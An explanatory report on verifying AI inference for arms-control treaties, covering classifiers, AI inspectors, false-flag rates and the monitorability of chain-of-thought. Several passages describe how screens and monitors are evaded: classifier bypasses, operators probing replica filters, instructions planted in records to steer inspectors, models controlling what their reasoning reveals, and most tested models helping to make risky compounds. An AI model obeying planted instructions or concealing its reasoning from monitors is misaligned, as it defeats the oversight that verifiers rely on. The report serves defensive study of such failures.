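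Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. At that price, running it on all 17 billion a day would cost about $8.3 million daily, or $3 billion a year. That is a third of the price of the data center in Cankaya's cost comparison, far above the 1% ideal for the whole verification system.

Clio's privacy protections also limit what it can find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, reports that the ordinary version discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. This would hide a small prohibited project. For safety work, Anthropic switches that protection off and can trace the results to individual accounts.

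### Fixed rules

The simplest way to screen text is to search it for keywords. This flags a historian's writing about nerve gas and misses a request that uses another name for it. In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a more precise screen for chemistry that checks the substance and the requested action separately. One part of the system looks the compound up in official registers and estimates how closely it resembles known drugs and poisons. A small language model classifies the user's aim as learning about the compound, protecting people from it, making or altering it, or obtaining it.

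The system answers questions about properties and protection even for dangerous compounds. It blocks requests to make or obtain a compound that the first part has flagged, and holds unclear cases for review. In a test with access to a register, it blocked 93.9% of the requests to make or obtain risky compounds and held the rest. It allowed 98.3% of the requests for information or protection. But it blocked or held 25.1% of requests to make or obtain ordinary compounds. That rate may be acceptable for a filter in front of automated laboratory equipment, where a wrong block causes some delay, but it is far too high to justify accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

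A list also misses anything that nobody has added yet. Shao and colleagues replayed the history of drug control, giving the program at each date only the compounds that regulators had listed by then. Screening by structure and physical properties was less likely to catch a newly controlled compound if its core structure matched no earlier entry.

A verifier also cannot count on approved models to refuse prohibited requests. Shao and colleagues asked 22 models for help making or obtaining 100 compounds that appear in records of risky substances, and 74.8% of the answers gave substantive help.

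### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to separate permitted from prohibited text by training on examples, so nobody has to write out every rule. Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), work in two stages. A very cheap probe screens every exchange using the activations that the model computes anyway while it writes. For each token, the probe calculates

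score = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations and training has set the weights w and the constant b. Averaging the score over neighboring tokens keeps one odd word from triggering an alarm. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a larger classifier reads the answer together with the request. An auditing environment that replays an answer computes the same activations, so a verifier could run such a probe at almost no extra cost, though it would need one for each approved model.

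On Anthropic's real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. That figure includes correct flags, so false flags make up at most 0.05% of exchanges. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system, and no attack produced answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An earlier two-stage version withstood a similar test, but experts outside the test program later defeated it with substantial effort and automated tools.

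Disguising a request and its answer also makes the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two types of disguise to a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

The attackers in these tests played customers trying to get past a company's filter, but a verifier must consider that the company or its government may be the attacker. Ansari examined twenty ways of governing inference and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Screening inside the auditing environment would help, because the operator could not switch the classifier off. But Cankaya points out that attackers can practice on a replica of the system, and an operator with a copy of the classifier could search in private for wording that passes.

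*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how often an automated judge of harmful answers raises false alarms and how often it misses harmful answers. On cybersecurity, the judge wrongly flagged none of 92 harmless answers and missed 5 of 44 harmful ones (11.4%). With so few examples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4%. The human labels used to score the judge also contained mistakes. Across all subjects, the judge and the human labelers disagreed on 84 answers. Reviewers re-examined these without seeing either verdict and reversed the human label on 18.

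### AI inspectors

An AI inspector is a language model that reads a record, follows up on what it finds and returns a verdict. Cankaya describes one by Hausenloy and Li, which uses Claude and reports a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind them. In a demonstration, it used chip readings such as power and temperature to tell training from inference and to classify model size. This provides some evidence about whether an inspector can check a claim that a workload is inference, but none about whether it can recognize a prohibited use.

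In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) tested an inspector on material it had to understand. The inspector runs in a protected environment and searches the owner's private files. It answers questions from the verifier's AI agent, but may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The agent combines many such replies to answer a broader question.

Rowstron tried this on the code behind 21 computer science papers, in a simulated version of the protected environment. Two of the questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the system answered no every time. With the right paper, it answered yes in 37 of 42 cases, and the other five answers also seemed correct when Rowstron checked them.

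The system was less consistent on questions that needed more judgement, such as whether the code was good enough for everyday use or only a prototype. The answers to three such questions did not depend on the paper and should have been the same in both runs, but 18 of 63 changed. Rowstron describes these as the most borderline cases. Many questions about purpose would be borderline too.

This instability would cause trouble in Cankaya's auditing environment, which releases a verdict only if three sets of computers agree. They will agree if they all run the same inspector with identical settings, but then they will also make the same mistakes. Three different inspectors would give more independent verdicts, but would presumably often disagree on borderline cases.

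### Secrets in the verdict, instructions in the record

Restricting the inspector to a few possible replies limits how much each reply can reveal about the owner's secrets. A reply with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Without a limit on questions, a verifier could ask for a secret key one bit at a time. The limit has to cover all sessions together, because four sessions of 80 bits could reveal a 256-bit key. Rowstron also suggests letting the owner approve each question before the inspector answers it.

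A short verdict gives the verifier little information. Rowstron's system writes a full account of the inspector's reasoning, but encrypts it so that only the owner can read it. An operator could disclose this account to defend itself, but would keep it secret if guilty. Longer verdicts would expose more secrets. An article in War on the Rocks describes how this trade-off can escalate politically, because limits on exposure leave doubts that domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand still more assurance.

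The record may also contain text meant to steer the inspector, such as an instruction to ignore errors. The inspector has to read the files to judge them, so Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text out. The system relies instead on a signed log that preserves the attempt as evidence. That evidence would be weaker in a data center, where a customer could have written the instruction without the operator's knowledge.

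Programs that search for planted instructions also raise false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares two versions of such a detector. The second version detected 93% of attacks in one large category, up from 53% with the first, but false alarms rose from 92 to 178. The false alarms included a request for a company's customer-service number and a question about repairing a cracked pipe.

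A record can influence a model without containing any instruction. Yang and colleagues gave eight models the same 50 ambiguous security requests after an invented conversation. The models fully complied 81.0% of the time when the assistant in that conversation had already accepted the request, and 57.8% when it had refused. The experiment measured willingness to help, not skill at inspection, but an inspector that reads long conversations may be influenced in a similar way.

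### Why most flags are false

Suppose that one output in 100,000 is prohibited, and that a screening program catches 95% of prohibited outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted ones. A sample of 10,000 outputs then yields, on average,

10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.95 ≈ 0.1 correct flags, and
10,000 × 0.99999 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false flags.

Only about one flag in 106 is correct. The table shows how this depends on how common the violations are.

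| Prohibited outputs | Correct flags in a sample of 10,000 | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 17 billion | Almost 0 | 10 | Almost 0% |

A separate review can remove most false flags. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of them, a verifier who takes one such sample a day would make a false accusation about once every ten days. But reviewing the flags can't uncover a prohibited output that wasn't in the sample.

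A sample without any violations is weak evidence too. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, even if every check is perfect, 10,000 clean checks show with 95% confidence only that violations make up no more than 0.03% of the records. In a data center that answers 17 billion requests a day, there could still be up to about five million violations a day.

Random audits can still deter an operator that needs prohibited outputs in bulk. At one in 100,000, that data center would produce 170,000 of them a day. Daily samples of 10,000 would have about a 94% chance of catching at least one within a month, along with some 300 false flags. If the operator needs only one grave answer, such as a crucial step in making a weapon, the chance that the day's audit catches it is

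0.95 × 10,000 ÷ 17,000,000,000, or about 1 in 1.8 million.

Under Cankaya's deterrence rule, the penalty would have to be about 1.8 million times the expected gain. To have a real chance of catching that answer, the verifier has to screen everything or know where to look. Companies already run classifiers on live traffic, so screening everything is technically possible. But flagging 0.05% of 17 billion daily requests would produce 8.5 million flags a day. People could not read them all, and an AI inspector that sorted them would add its own errors.

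### What a prohibition has to specify

A program needs criteria it can test, and "no covert influence campaigns" is too vague for that, though it may be clear enough for a treaty's preamble. The table gives possible criteria for three of the uses on Cankaya's list.

| Prohibited use | What a program could check | What a person would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Covert influence campaigns | How many messages one customer orders on a political subject, and whether the customer has registered as their public author | Whether the customer hid who was behind the messages |
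| Fraud | Whether a message imitates a named bank or asks for a password | Whether it belongs to a scam, a novel or a staff training course |
| Helping unapproved users with chemical weapons | A list of substances, a list of forbidden actions and a register of approved users | Whether an unlisted substance is similar enough to a listed one |

Each criterion replaces the purpose with something a program can measure, so the program can misclassify some uses. If the limit is 1,000 political messages a day, the program will flag a large, honest campaign and pass a covert one that orders 900. The parties therefore have to decide which error they would rather accept. They also have to agree on a single register of substances, because national lists differ, and on how to handle requests the program can't classify.

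### Who decides the doubtful cases

Auditors have to judge the awkward cases that researchers can leave out of their data. Yang and colleagues had three experts independently review 300 security requests and discuss their disagreements, then kept 150 that all three accepted for the study. The experts still labeled 50 of those as ambiguous, because the requested ability had both good and bad uses or it was unclear whether the user had permission.

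Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification arrangements in past arms-control treaties between two countries, and in 58 of them the parties inspected each other. In treaties with more members, a body created by the treaty did the checking in 26% of cases and an existing outside body in 21%. Two rivals who judge each other's doubtful outputs would each have reason to favor their own side. They could create a joint panel with a neutral member who breaks ties, but that member would have to read some of the operator's confidential records.

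### When the parties dispute the rule itself

Better evidence cannot settle a disagreement about which uses to prohibit. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

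A complete record of military requests would not have resolved this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether the company could impose limits at all. Even if they had agreed on the two prohibitions, an auditor would still have needed to know how much human control a weapon must have, and how many people the government must watch before surveillance counts as "mass".

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This suggests a further obstacle for treaties, because a government that fears a domestic supplier's influence is unlikely to let a rival's software check what its armed forces ask a model to do.

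### Screening old records again

Cankaya's design lets the verifier screen stored records again with better software, which can uncover violations the first program missed. If a verifier samples 10,000 records a day and one in 100,000 is prohibited, a year's sample contains about 37 prohibited outputs. If the first program detects half of them and a later one detects 95%, the second screening finds about 16 more.

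The later program should apply the rule that was in force when the operator did the work. Otherwise an operator could face penalties for something the agreement allowed at the time. Re-screening also won't deter violations if the result comes too late for a penalty to matter, and each round produces new false flags.

Stored records are especially useful for finding a single serious request. If a whistleblower names a customer and a date, the verifier can ask for those records directly instead of hoping that a sample includes them. In arms control, such targeted checks are called challenge inspections, and Uppsala University found them mainly in treaties with their own inspection body.

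Future inspectors may be more capable but have less of a model's reasoning to read. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can show how a model understood its task. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pre-training, so it will probably keep growing.

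Cankaya's example rules would require developers to build models that cannot do their tasks without readable reasoning. If developers do not accept such a rule, inspectors could try to learn more from the activations they recompute during replay, but the institute says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.
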